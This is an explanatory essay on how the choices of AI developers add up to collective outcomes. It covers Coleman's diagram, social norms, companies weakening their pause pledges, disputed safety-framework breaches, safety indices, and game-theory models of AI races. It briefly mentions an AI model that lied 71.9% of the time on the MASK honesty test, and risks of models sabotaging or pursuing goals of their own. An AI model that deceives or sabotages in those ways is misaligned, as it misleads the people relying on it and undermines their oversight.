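# How the choices of AI developers and users add up to collective outcomes

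## What it means to explain a collective outcome by individual choices

A collective outcome is a fact about a whole population of people or organisations, such as the number of companies that keep a promise, the pace of an industry, or the habits millions of users develop. Explaining one by individual choices means saying which actors chose what, why, and how their choices together produced the result. Social scientists have explained segregated neighbourhoods, panics and the rise of capitalism this way. The approach suits AI because a handful of competing companies build the most capable systems, a very large public uses them, and nobody directs the whole process.

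A recent example involves pause pledges, which are companies' promises to stop developing or deploying an AI model if the required safeguards are not in place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave one in 2023 in its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, reports that by July Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally.

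Yet leaders at three of the four companies have spoken in favour of going slower. At the World Economic Forum's 2026 meeting in Davos, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said a slightly slower pace might be good but would require some coordination. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years to the one or two years he himself thought possible. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. In June, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

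Remarks like these are easy to make. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind and OpenAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct, so perhaps the leaders did not mean what they said. But even if they did, companies that each want more caution can still end up with less of it collectively, and this can happen in several ways.

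### Levels and mechanisms

The micro level is the beliefs, preferences and choices of the individual actors, here four companies. The macro outcome is the fact about the whole population that needs explaining, here that none of the four still holds to its original pledge. "Micro" and "macro" are relative terms. Ylikoski (2021) points out in *Understanding the Coleman boat* that James Coleman, the American sociologist whose work shaped this way of thinking, applied "macro" to anything from an exchange between two people to a nation state.

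The collective outcome has to be stated exactly, because different measures of the same trend can call for different explanations. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks, tracing 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions, and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Because this figure is based on commitments, a company that rewrites a long document affects it more than one that edits a short document. Zhu's coding rules also count a commitment as weakened if the same revision both strengthened and weakened it. A count of companies, such as "four companies out of four", would be the same even if each had altered only one sentence.

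Aggregation is the step from many individual choices to one collective result, whether by adding, voting, competing or copying. A social mechanism is the chain of actions and interactions by which individual choices bring about a macro outcome. *Deconstructing Explanation by Mechanism* counts nine definitions of the term in Hedström and Ylikoski's 2010 review, *Causal Mechanisms in the Social Sciences*, but finds that the definitions in the literature share the idea of a regular pattern of specific kinds of events. By that standard, a chronicle of one company's meetings is not a mechanism unless the same chain of events could happen again elsewhere. A correlation alone is not a mechanism either. "Pledges weaken when competition grows" may be true, but it joins two macro facts and leaves out what people did in between.

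Knowing the steps between a cause and a collective outcome helps us judge claims that one leads to the other. Ylikoski imagines a university whose leaders believe that changing professors' salaries will improve its research. If nobody can give a plausible and supported account of whose behaviour would change, and how those changes would add up to better research, there is good reason to doubt the claim. Someone who has such an account also knows under what conditions changing salaries would improve research, and what would prevent it.

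### Coleman's diagram

In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), Coleman drew the explanation of a collective outcome by individual choices as a diagram with four corners. The upper corners are macro facts, with a condition on the left and an outcome on the right. The lower corners are micro facts, with what the actors believe, want and are able to do on the left and what they do on the right. One arrow runs down the left side, one along the bottom and one up the right side. Their shape gives the diagram its nickname, Coleman's boat.

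Coleman's favourite illustration was Max Weber's thesis that Protestantism helped to bring about capitalism. The arrow down is the situation step, in which Protestant doctrine gives its adherents certain values. The arrow along the bottom is the action step, in which people with those values adopt a certain attitude to economic life. The arrow up is the combination step, in which the attitudes of many people help to bring about a capitalist economy. The arrow across the top, from Protestantism to capitalism, represents Weber's thesis itself, which the other three are supposed to support. Raub (2023), in *Coleman's Diagram*, calls the three steps bridge assumptions, theory of action and transformation rules, terms that recur in the sociological literature.

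Each arrow stands for a claim that could be false. Ylikoski reads it as the claim that one thing makes a difference to another. For example, if a parliament changes the law on parental leave, workers have new opportunities to look after small children, and so their working hours over the year change. Without the new law, their hours would have stayed the same.

The diagram is a checklist for explanations, and *Explanation in Sociology and Coleman's Diagram*, an article of January 2026, distinguishes it from theory and from explanation itself. Using the diagram does not require assuming that people calculate costs and benefits. Coleman preferred a simple model of rational choice because it kept the action step manageable. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) work through a similar sequence with actors who do not weigh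 costs and benefits at all, but act by asking what a person like them does in a situation like this one. Some philosophers, including Little (2012) in *Explanatory Autonomy and Coleman's Boat*, deny that every social explanation has to pass through individuals.

### The pause pledges, step by step

There is testimony about the situation step. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its framework, it described the conditions that had made the old one hard to keep. Tests of dangerous capabilities had turned out too ambiguous to show that a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards the old policy would have required for later models might be impossible for one company to build alone. One executive also cited competitors, telling *TIME*, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions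 to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

The action step leads from those beliefs to a choice. Anthropic divided its policy into measures it plans to take whatever others do and measures it recommends for the whole industry, and in doing so it dropped its old promise to pause. Explaining this choice by the beliefs requires an assumption about the company's aims. Its leaders may want safety and think they would lose their influence over it by falling behind, or they may want revenue. Either aim would produce this revision, and the company's published reasons are weak evidence of which one it had, because they mainly show what it was willing to publish.

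The account has less detail at the combination step, where it needs to explain what connected the four companies' decisions to revise their pledges. Each company may have faced the same conditions and reached the same conclusion alone, in which case the outcome is a simple count of separate decisions. One company's retreat may have given the others a reason, or an excuse, to follow. Or all four may have been watching a competitor outside the group. The result is four revised pledges in each case, but the differences matter to anyone who wants the pledges back. If the companies acted independently, persuading one of them restores one pledge, but if they influenced each other, persuading one might bring back several, or the restored pledge might collapse within months because the others had not moved.

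Some evidence points to a connection. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own first policy. Anthropic had hoped for this upward movement, which it called a "race to the top". According to the Future of Life Institute, some of the weakened pledges now include conditions about competitors. This evidence doesn't prove a connection, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind may already have been preparing their frameworks, and a clause that permits a company to react to a rival doesn't show that it did.

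An AI company can evidently stop training for a while on its own, although this doesn't make the others stop. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI reported on 26 August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The simplest version of the combination step, that no company can slow down alone, is therefore too strong.

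Coleman thought scholars neglected the combination step more than any other. He complained that Weber was "almost totally silent" on how the economic behaviour of many individuals added up to capitalist development. The neglect is understandable. An investigator can ask executives what they believed about their rivals and why they changed a policy, but nobody decided that all four policies should change, so there is nobody to ask why they all did.

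### The same motives, different totals

An invented example shows how much can depend on this step. Ten companies are about to release similar products. Nine of them think four weeks of safety testing is right, and the tenth thinks one week is enough. All ten are somewhat unsure, and if they could see how long a company that had already released had tested, they would use that figure instead of their own. All ten also want customers. These motives stay fixed throughout. The question is how many weeks of testing the average customer's product has had.

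Suppose first that the companies cannot see each other's figures and the customers divide evenly among them. The choices simply add up, and the answer is 3.7 weeks. Suppose instead that the companies release one after another and publish their figures, and each copies the one before. Every product then gets four weeks of testing if one of the nine goes first, and one week if the tenth company does. If the order is random, the average over many such industries is again 3.7 weeks, though no single industry would have that average. Finally, suppose the figures are hidden again, all ten companies begin testing on the same day, and every customer signs up with whichever releases first. The answer is then one week, because the nine companies that test for four weeks, as they wished, have no customers.

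Thomas Schelling made this kind of reasoning famous in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). In his best-known model, families on a checkerboard move if they are dissatisfied with the mix of their neighbours. Each move changes both the neighbourhood the family leaves and the one it joins, so families that had been content may now want to move as well. The board can end up highly segregated even though no family favours segregation. Ylikoski concludes that neither the motives nor the outcome can be inferred from the other. The weakening of the pledges is therefore poor evidence that the companies never wanted caution, and even if one could establish that the companies were sincere, this would not guarantee that the pledges would last.

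Coleman used "rules of the game" to mean the arrangements that carry the consequences of one actor's behaviour to others and turn their combined behaviour into a result. *Causal pathways through Coleman's boat* (2012) describes his illustration, a simulation game in which roles give players their goals, and rules determine which moves are permitted and how each move affects everyone else. In the invented example, only rules of this kind changed.

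Ylikoski thinks the metaphor is too simple for processes that unfold over time, so he adds an arrow to the diagram from what actors do back to what they believe and want. His example is the ranking of American law schools by *US News*. Most deans at first thought the rankings were incompetent and harmful, but applicants used them, so the deans had to care. Employers then began to judge graduates by the rankings, which made them matter more to applicants and put more pressure on the deans. Schools changed whom they admitted and how they spent their money to rise in the rankings. If the pause pledges weakened through a similar loop, each revision became part of the situation in which the next company decided.

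### When a rule is a norm

Such a loop can run only if the actors care what the others do. For rules of conduct, the concept of a norm describes this dependence. In the chapter *The Rules We Live By* of *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri defines social norms by the expectations and preferences of the people who follow them. The definition concerns situations in which interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it applies to such a situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation), and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). Some people prefer to follow the rule only if they might be punished for breaking it, but others' expectations are enough for the rest.

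The test is whether a company would keep its pledge if it learned that the others had dropped theirs. A company that would keep it regardless is following its own principle. The executive's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" suggests that Anthropic's preference was conditional, or had become so, although the original pledge applied whatever rivals did.

Bicchieri also separates the existence of a norm from its being followed. A norm exists if enough people would follow it given the right expectations, but they follow it only when they hold those expectations. The weakening of four pledges could therefore have either of two explanations, and the text of the policies doesn't show which is true. The companies may all still be willing to pause if they could count on the others, but have lost confidence in one another, which verification or a binding agreement might restore. Or they may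 no longer be willing to pause on any terms, in which case better information about rivals would change nothing.

### Who the individual is

So far, we have treated a company as a single actor with beliefs and wishes. Coleman thought it useful for some investigations to treat formal organisations as purposive actors, but in other research the coherence of their action "would itself be taken as problematic". In AI, there are three main candidates for the individual, and which one to use depends on the outcome to be explained.

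When the outcome is a widespread habit or the character of a popular product, the natural unit of explanation is the user. One user's choice hardly matters, and the company often combines users' choices itself, for example when it trains a model on millions of ratings. When the outcome is a company's own policy, the unit is the employee, and the company moves to the macro level. When the outcome belongs to the industry, as with the pledges, the unit is the company, since each company issues one policy in its own name.

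One problem with that last simplification is that a statement about what "OpenAI wants" hides disagreement within the company. After a security breach in the summer of 2026, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", went further and said that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down", as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

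Treating a company as a single decision-maker also hides who within it has the power to decide. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the company's executives. If a few people decide a company's policy, that policy may be the same whether most staff favour a pause or hardly any do.

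Treating a company as one person also hides the fact that no one in a large organisation knows everything it does. Zhu considers two explanations for why companies leave changes to their safety frameworks out of their own published summaries. The first comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* launch decision. In a specialised organisation nobody sees the whole, so the people who write the summary record only the changes they know about. In that case, they should omit favourable and unfavourable changes about equally often. The second explanation is that organisations keep what they display separate from what they do, in which case unfavourable changes should be harder to find. Zhu found that the summaries failed to identify clearly 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, against 52% of those that strengthened one, and the difference was in the same direction in seven of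 eight pairs of versions. This pattern fits the second explanation better, though language models did the first coding and no human besides Zhu coded the changes independently. It does not establish that anyone meant to conceal anything. An analyst who treats the company as one person can hardly ask which explanation is right, because a person who revises a promise presumably knows what has changed.

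## How AI companies' safety commitments changed between 2023 and 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, AI companies rewrote safety commitments, broke them, and changed how they behaved in matters where their policies required nothing. These changes did not always make them less cautious. Accusations of backsliding often treat the three as the same thing, but they need different evidence. Anyone can find a rewritten commitment by comparing two versions of a document, while showing a breach requires establishing both what the text required and what the company did.

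### The pause pledge, version by version

Anthropic's September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of its kind. Its if-then commitments required the company to have stronger safeguards in place if a model reached a dangerous capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, describing levels 2 and 3 in detail but leaving level 4 and above largely undefined because nobody yet knew what such models would require.

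The pause pledge followed from this design. GovAI quotes Anthropic as promising "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had measures that kept the risk acceptable. From the start, the pledge included a competitor clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival's were weaker. The clause initially applied only in an "extreme emergency", but it applied more widely from the second version on.

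Anthropic then revised other parts of the policy three times but kept the pledge. The changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists these revisions. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the rules for testing models less specific but added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research. Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2, in May 2025, no longer required level-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic began applying the level-3 safeguards to some of its models that month.

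Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. It also reduced some commitments to industry-wide recommendations, including security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, and removed one of the thresholds for automated AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic had announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder. By the time it removed the threshold, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, so the change ended an obligation that the company was partly meeting voluntarily.

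The newer policy still provides for pauses. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December, Anthropic promises to delay a very capable model if the company has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that their own models are safe. Since April the text has also included the possibility of pausing in other circumstances, which Anthropic says it "would strongly consider". Anthropic no longer promises to pause in the hardest case, where a dangerous model is ready, the safeguards are not, and careless competitors are close behind.

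### Why Anthropic dropped it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes its changes to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was acting on a forecast of what its competitors would do rather than on experience of pausing and losing ground.

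Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was the executive who complained of competitors "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was more concerned with the pledge's effect inside Anthropic. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to slow down or stop, at enormous cost. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that no model had. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted the pressure gone and had been arguing for the change for about a year.

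Anyone hoping to restore the pledge could address Kaplan's objection with an agreement that bound every developer. Karnofsky's objection calls for testing by someone outside the company, because a company that tests its own models would have a reason to find them safe even under such an agreement.

GovAI's reviewers disliked the new policy at first but came to accept most of it. They thought that dropping the pledge to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so in breach of the pledge would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. They also thought an actual pause would have been a credible sign that the company considered the danger serious. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred that it drop the pledge openly rather than leave in place a promise it would not keep. They still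 objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it could have made more commitments that did not depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for safety work. And they worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### Breaches and disputed breaches

Anthropic has reported some of its own breaches. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal. In response to the delay, it extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be right, but tests that took as long as the late round would no longer count as a breach.

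More serious accusations come from the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. The clearest case Gallagher describes concerns xAI, the maker of the Grok models. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI did not dispute the figure but replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model acts on its own, as coding models do.

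Whether OpenAI broke its safety framework in February 2026 depends on how one sentence in the framework is read. That month the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring safeguards for such a model against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to test for. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the same text and found no ambiguity.

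The facts are uncertain in Google's case. Its framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations, which showed the model was safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If so, the public used a frontier model for a week while Google cited tests of its predecessor. But if Google did the further evaluations before releasing Deep Think, it may have followed its framework and only failed to publish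 the results.

None of the three companies admitted a breach, and no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release. The cases are stronger evidence that companies interpret unclear rules in favour of releasing a model than that they knowingly break clear ones. They do not show how often this happens, because the Midas Project looks for violations and has little reason to write about a company that kept its promises.

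### Grades and scores

Outsiders have turned to indices to compare companies over time. For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The experts used evidence gathered up to 3 June, most of it public, and questionnaire responses from five of the companies. Each company's final grade is an average of the experts' marks.

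| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Grade for safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

Four of the eight companies graded both times did worse in 2026, and only Meta did better. The comparison is rough because the 2026 edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use, and the experts chose their own weights. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers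 download a model and add their own safety controls.

The grades are weak evidence about the pause pledges. In the first edition after Anthropic dropped its pledge, the company kept its C+ and received the best mark for its framework. The evidence for a general retreat is the reviewers' written finding on the four companies, and its phrase "weakened or voided" covers a wide range of changes. The institute recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse their changes on pausing but does not ask this of OpenAI or Meta, so the four cases may differ considerably in severity.

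The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led group of researchers, measures only how much companies disclose about their models. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in the 2025 edition. The 2025 edition revised the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the average could have fallen even if no company had become more secretive.

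### Conduct that moved both ways

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications of their models. According to the Future of Life Institute, they gradually reversed this between 2024 and 2026 and now actively seek defence partnerships, as do xAI and Mistral. Anthropic kept some limits, and gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The institute's reviewers still criticised the company for its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that caused mass civilian deaths. When an interviewer pressed Amodei on Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the model. He maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines because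 a human had made the final decision, although a ban on military applications would have prohibited it regardless.

Anthropic later became more cautious about the pace of development than its policy required. On 30 November 2026, nine months after the company deleted its promise to pause, Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. It would try a 14-day wait before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. In remarks quoted by Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

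The delay also doesn't seem to fit either situation in which Anthropic promises one under version 3.4. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described a race in which American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A few months is hardly a clear lead, and nobody has shown that all of Anthropic's rivals have strong safeguards. The company apparently chose to wait when its policy didn't require it to. However, six weeks is a modest delay, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends. In the same essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

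### What exactly weakened

Safety frameworks became more common. GovAI counts eleven companies that followed Anthropic in adopting one, and California, New York and the European Union have since built rules on the idea. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still telling four of the nine companies it assessed to publish a full framework. These laws also do not always make a company's strictest commitments binding. Gallagher notes that Anthropic met California's law with a separate and much thinner document, which left its detailed policy voluntary.

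Version 3.0 also kept Anthropic's existing level-3 protections and committed the company to maintaining them whatever its competitors did. It required Anthropic to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. These assess the overall danger from the company's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it went ahead with them. Version 3.0 also added a public list of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of them, on finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, in October 2026, almost three months early.

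Leading companies weakened their promises to stop, at their own expense and largely regardless of their rivals, if they could not make their next models safe enough. If norm erosion means either that fewer actors follow a norm or that the norm requires less, this was erosion in the second sense. More companies had safety frameworks in 2026 than in 2023, but the leading companies' frameworks required less of them in the situations where caution would hurt their business most.

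It is harder to say whether the companies also became less willing to pause. Anthropic put its level-3 safeguards in place at what it called reasonable cost. By its own account, it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels whose safeguards it doubted it could build alone. It never had to choose between pausing and breaking its pledge, so nobody knows which it would have done.

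## Competition that lowers safety although every developer would prefer more of it

Anthropic justified dropping its pause pledge by predicting that if it stopped, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. A company could reason this way even if it and all its rivals wanted to be careful. Whether the reasoning is right depends largely on how much a company gains by being first and how badly a disaster would hurt it. One way to work this out is game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

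### Two companies and two ways of working

Suppose two companies are building the same powerful AI system, and only the one that finishes first matters. Each can work carefully, with a 5% risk of disaster if it wins, or fast, with a 30% risk. Neither sees the other's choice. If both choose the same way, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a company that works fast against a careful rival wins 90% of the time. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser. In a disaster, each company loses D, whichever of them caused it.

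If both companies work carefully, each has a 47.5% chance of winning safely (half of 95%), and there is a 5% chance that both lose D. Each company's expected payoff is therefore 47.5 − 0.05D. If only one works fast, it has a 63% chance of winning safely (90% of 70%). The chance of disaster is then 27.5%, of which 27 points come from the fast company's wins and 0.5 points from the careful company's. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

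| A company's own choice | Rival works carefully | Rival works fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 47.5 − 0.05D | 9.5 − 0.275D |
| Fast | 63 − 0.275D | 35 − 0.3D |

Both companies always do better if both are careful than if both are fast. But neither controls the other, so each has to work out its best choice given what its rival does. If the rival is careful, being fast is better when 63 − 0.275D is more than 47.5 − 0.05D, that is, when D is below about 69. If the rival is fast, being fast is better when 35 − 0.3D is more than 9.5 − 0.275D, that is, when D is below 1,020.

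When D is below 69, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each actor does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if none did. If D is 50, two careful companies get 45 each, but either could get about 49 if it alone switched to fast work. If both switch, they get 20 each. Both working fast is the only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing alone.

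When D is between 69 and 1,020, the two companies are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to match the other's choice. If D is 200, a company facing a careful rival gets 37.5 by being careful and only 8 by working fast. Facing a fast rival, it loses 25 by working fast and 45.5 by being careful. There are now two equilibria, one with both careful and one with both fast, and the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. If D is 100, a company should be careful only if it is at least 77% sure that its rival will be. That threshold falls to 41% if D is 200 and to about 12% if D is 500.

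When D is above 1,020, careful work is the better choice for a company whatever its rival does. The threshold is this high because caution gives a company little protection against a reckless rival, lowering the chance of disaster only from 30% to 27.5%.

Two companies with the same technology and the same odds can therefore be in any of three different situations, all of which people would call a race. In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that the rival is being careful doesn't change a company's best choice, so someone has to alter the payoffs, for instance by fining fast work. In the assurance game, such proof may be enough to make both companies careful. D is the company's own estimate of how bad a disaster would be. Executives who picture a lawsuit and a bad year might put it below 69, while executives who think a disaster could kill their own families might put it far above 1,020.

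### Which game AI companies are playing

Commentators usually describe this competition as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios called the companies' position a "classic" one, and the term is in the title of a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Axios supported the label with the petition "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, acknowledged that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing alone. But a company that slows alone also loses out in an assurance game. The two games differ in what a company would do if it were sure that the others were slowing down, and the petition doesn't establish that.

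*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, analyzes a similar example in which each side either builds superintelligent AI or does not. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the winner is unlikely to lose control of its AI, and becomes an assurance game as that probability rises. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes when the probability of losing control reaches 10%. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10%, so by their estimates an agreement could hold without punishment if each side could check that the other was complying.

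Much of this debate is about countries rather than companies. Some Americans favour racing because they assume that superintelligent AI would bring decisive military power and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that these same assumptions imply a "trust dilemma", in which restraint is rational if each side can trust the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the prisoner's dilemma behind the case for racing but disputes it, arguing in part that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

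In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) add a case that cannot arise between two identical companies. If one country is ahead and fears catastrophe, it may prefer to pause, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to get ahead. They also find that the smaller the winner's advantage over the loser, the less harmful a catastrophe has to be for pausing to be rational.

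*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more pessimistically, that making a shared catastrophe worse does not deter racing, although making the responsible party pay for it, or sharing the prize, can. The two-company example is close to this case. If a careful company facing a fast rival ran the full 30% risk instead of 27.5%, D would cancel out of the comparison, and the company would do better to work fast too, however terrible the disaster. Whether a worse disaster deters racing therefore depends largely on whether one company's caution makes everyone safer or only changes who causes the disaster.

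### Racing to the precipice

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Any number of teams can compete. Each has a random capability between 0 and some maximum and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI succeeds. Enmity runs from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

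Enmity is another way to express D. In the two-company example, losing is 100 worse than winning, and a disaster is 100 + D worse than winning. Enmity is the first difference divided by the second, or 100/(100 + D). It is 1 when D is 0 and falls to a half when D is 100.

In the simplest version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. There are n teams with enmity e and maximum capability μ, and they all choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. Teams therefore cut safety more when there are more of them or when they mind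 losing more, and less when maximum capability is higher, because skill then matters more relative to risk-taking.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
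|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities generally increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners that an ignorant team lacks. However, when capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. And when teams know only their own capability and it matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the weak teams that take risks hardly ever win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states competing over a dangerous military technology, finds that information can either increase or reduce the danger, since rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less.

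### When unsafe development spreads

While Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams calculate their best strategy, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume that developers imitate whoever is doing well. In their model, developers race through a fixed number of steps, with a small benefit at each and a large prize at the end. Unsafe developers avoid the cost of precautions and move s times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

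In a short race, effectively only the final prize matters. Two developers split it whether both work safely or both work unsafely. If both are unsafe, they get it s times as soon, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Both are therefore better off if they both work safely when s(1 − p) < 1, which is the same as p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe work spreads only under a stricter condition, because a safe developer who meets an unsafe one gets none of the prize. If half of a developer's rivals are safe and half are unsafe, a safe developer gets half the prize in half its races and nothing in the other half. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against safe rivals and half against unsafe ones, which is three times as much on average before allowing for speed and setbacks. Once these are included, safe work spreads only if 3s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

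If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, it takes over when the risk of a setback is below 78%. Between 33% and 78%, this happens even though all the developers would be better off working safely. Below 33%, they are better off with unsafe work, and above 78%, safe work prevails. Developers who copy their rivals make little difference in a short race, because they are already behind by the time they start copying. With more teams, the range in which unsafe work spreads against the common interest grows until safe work no longer prevails at any level of risk.

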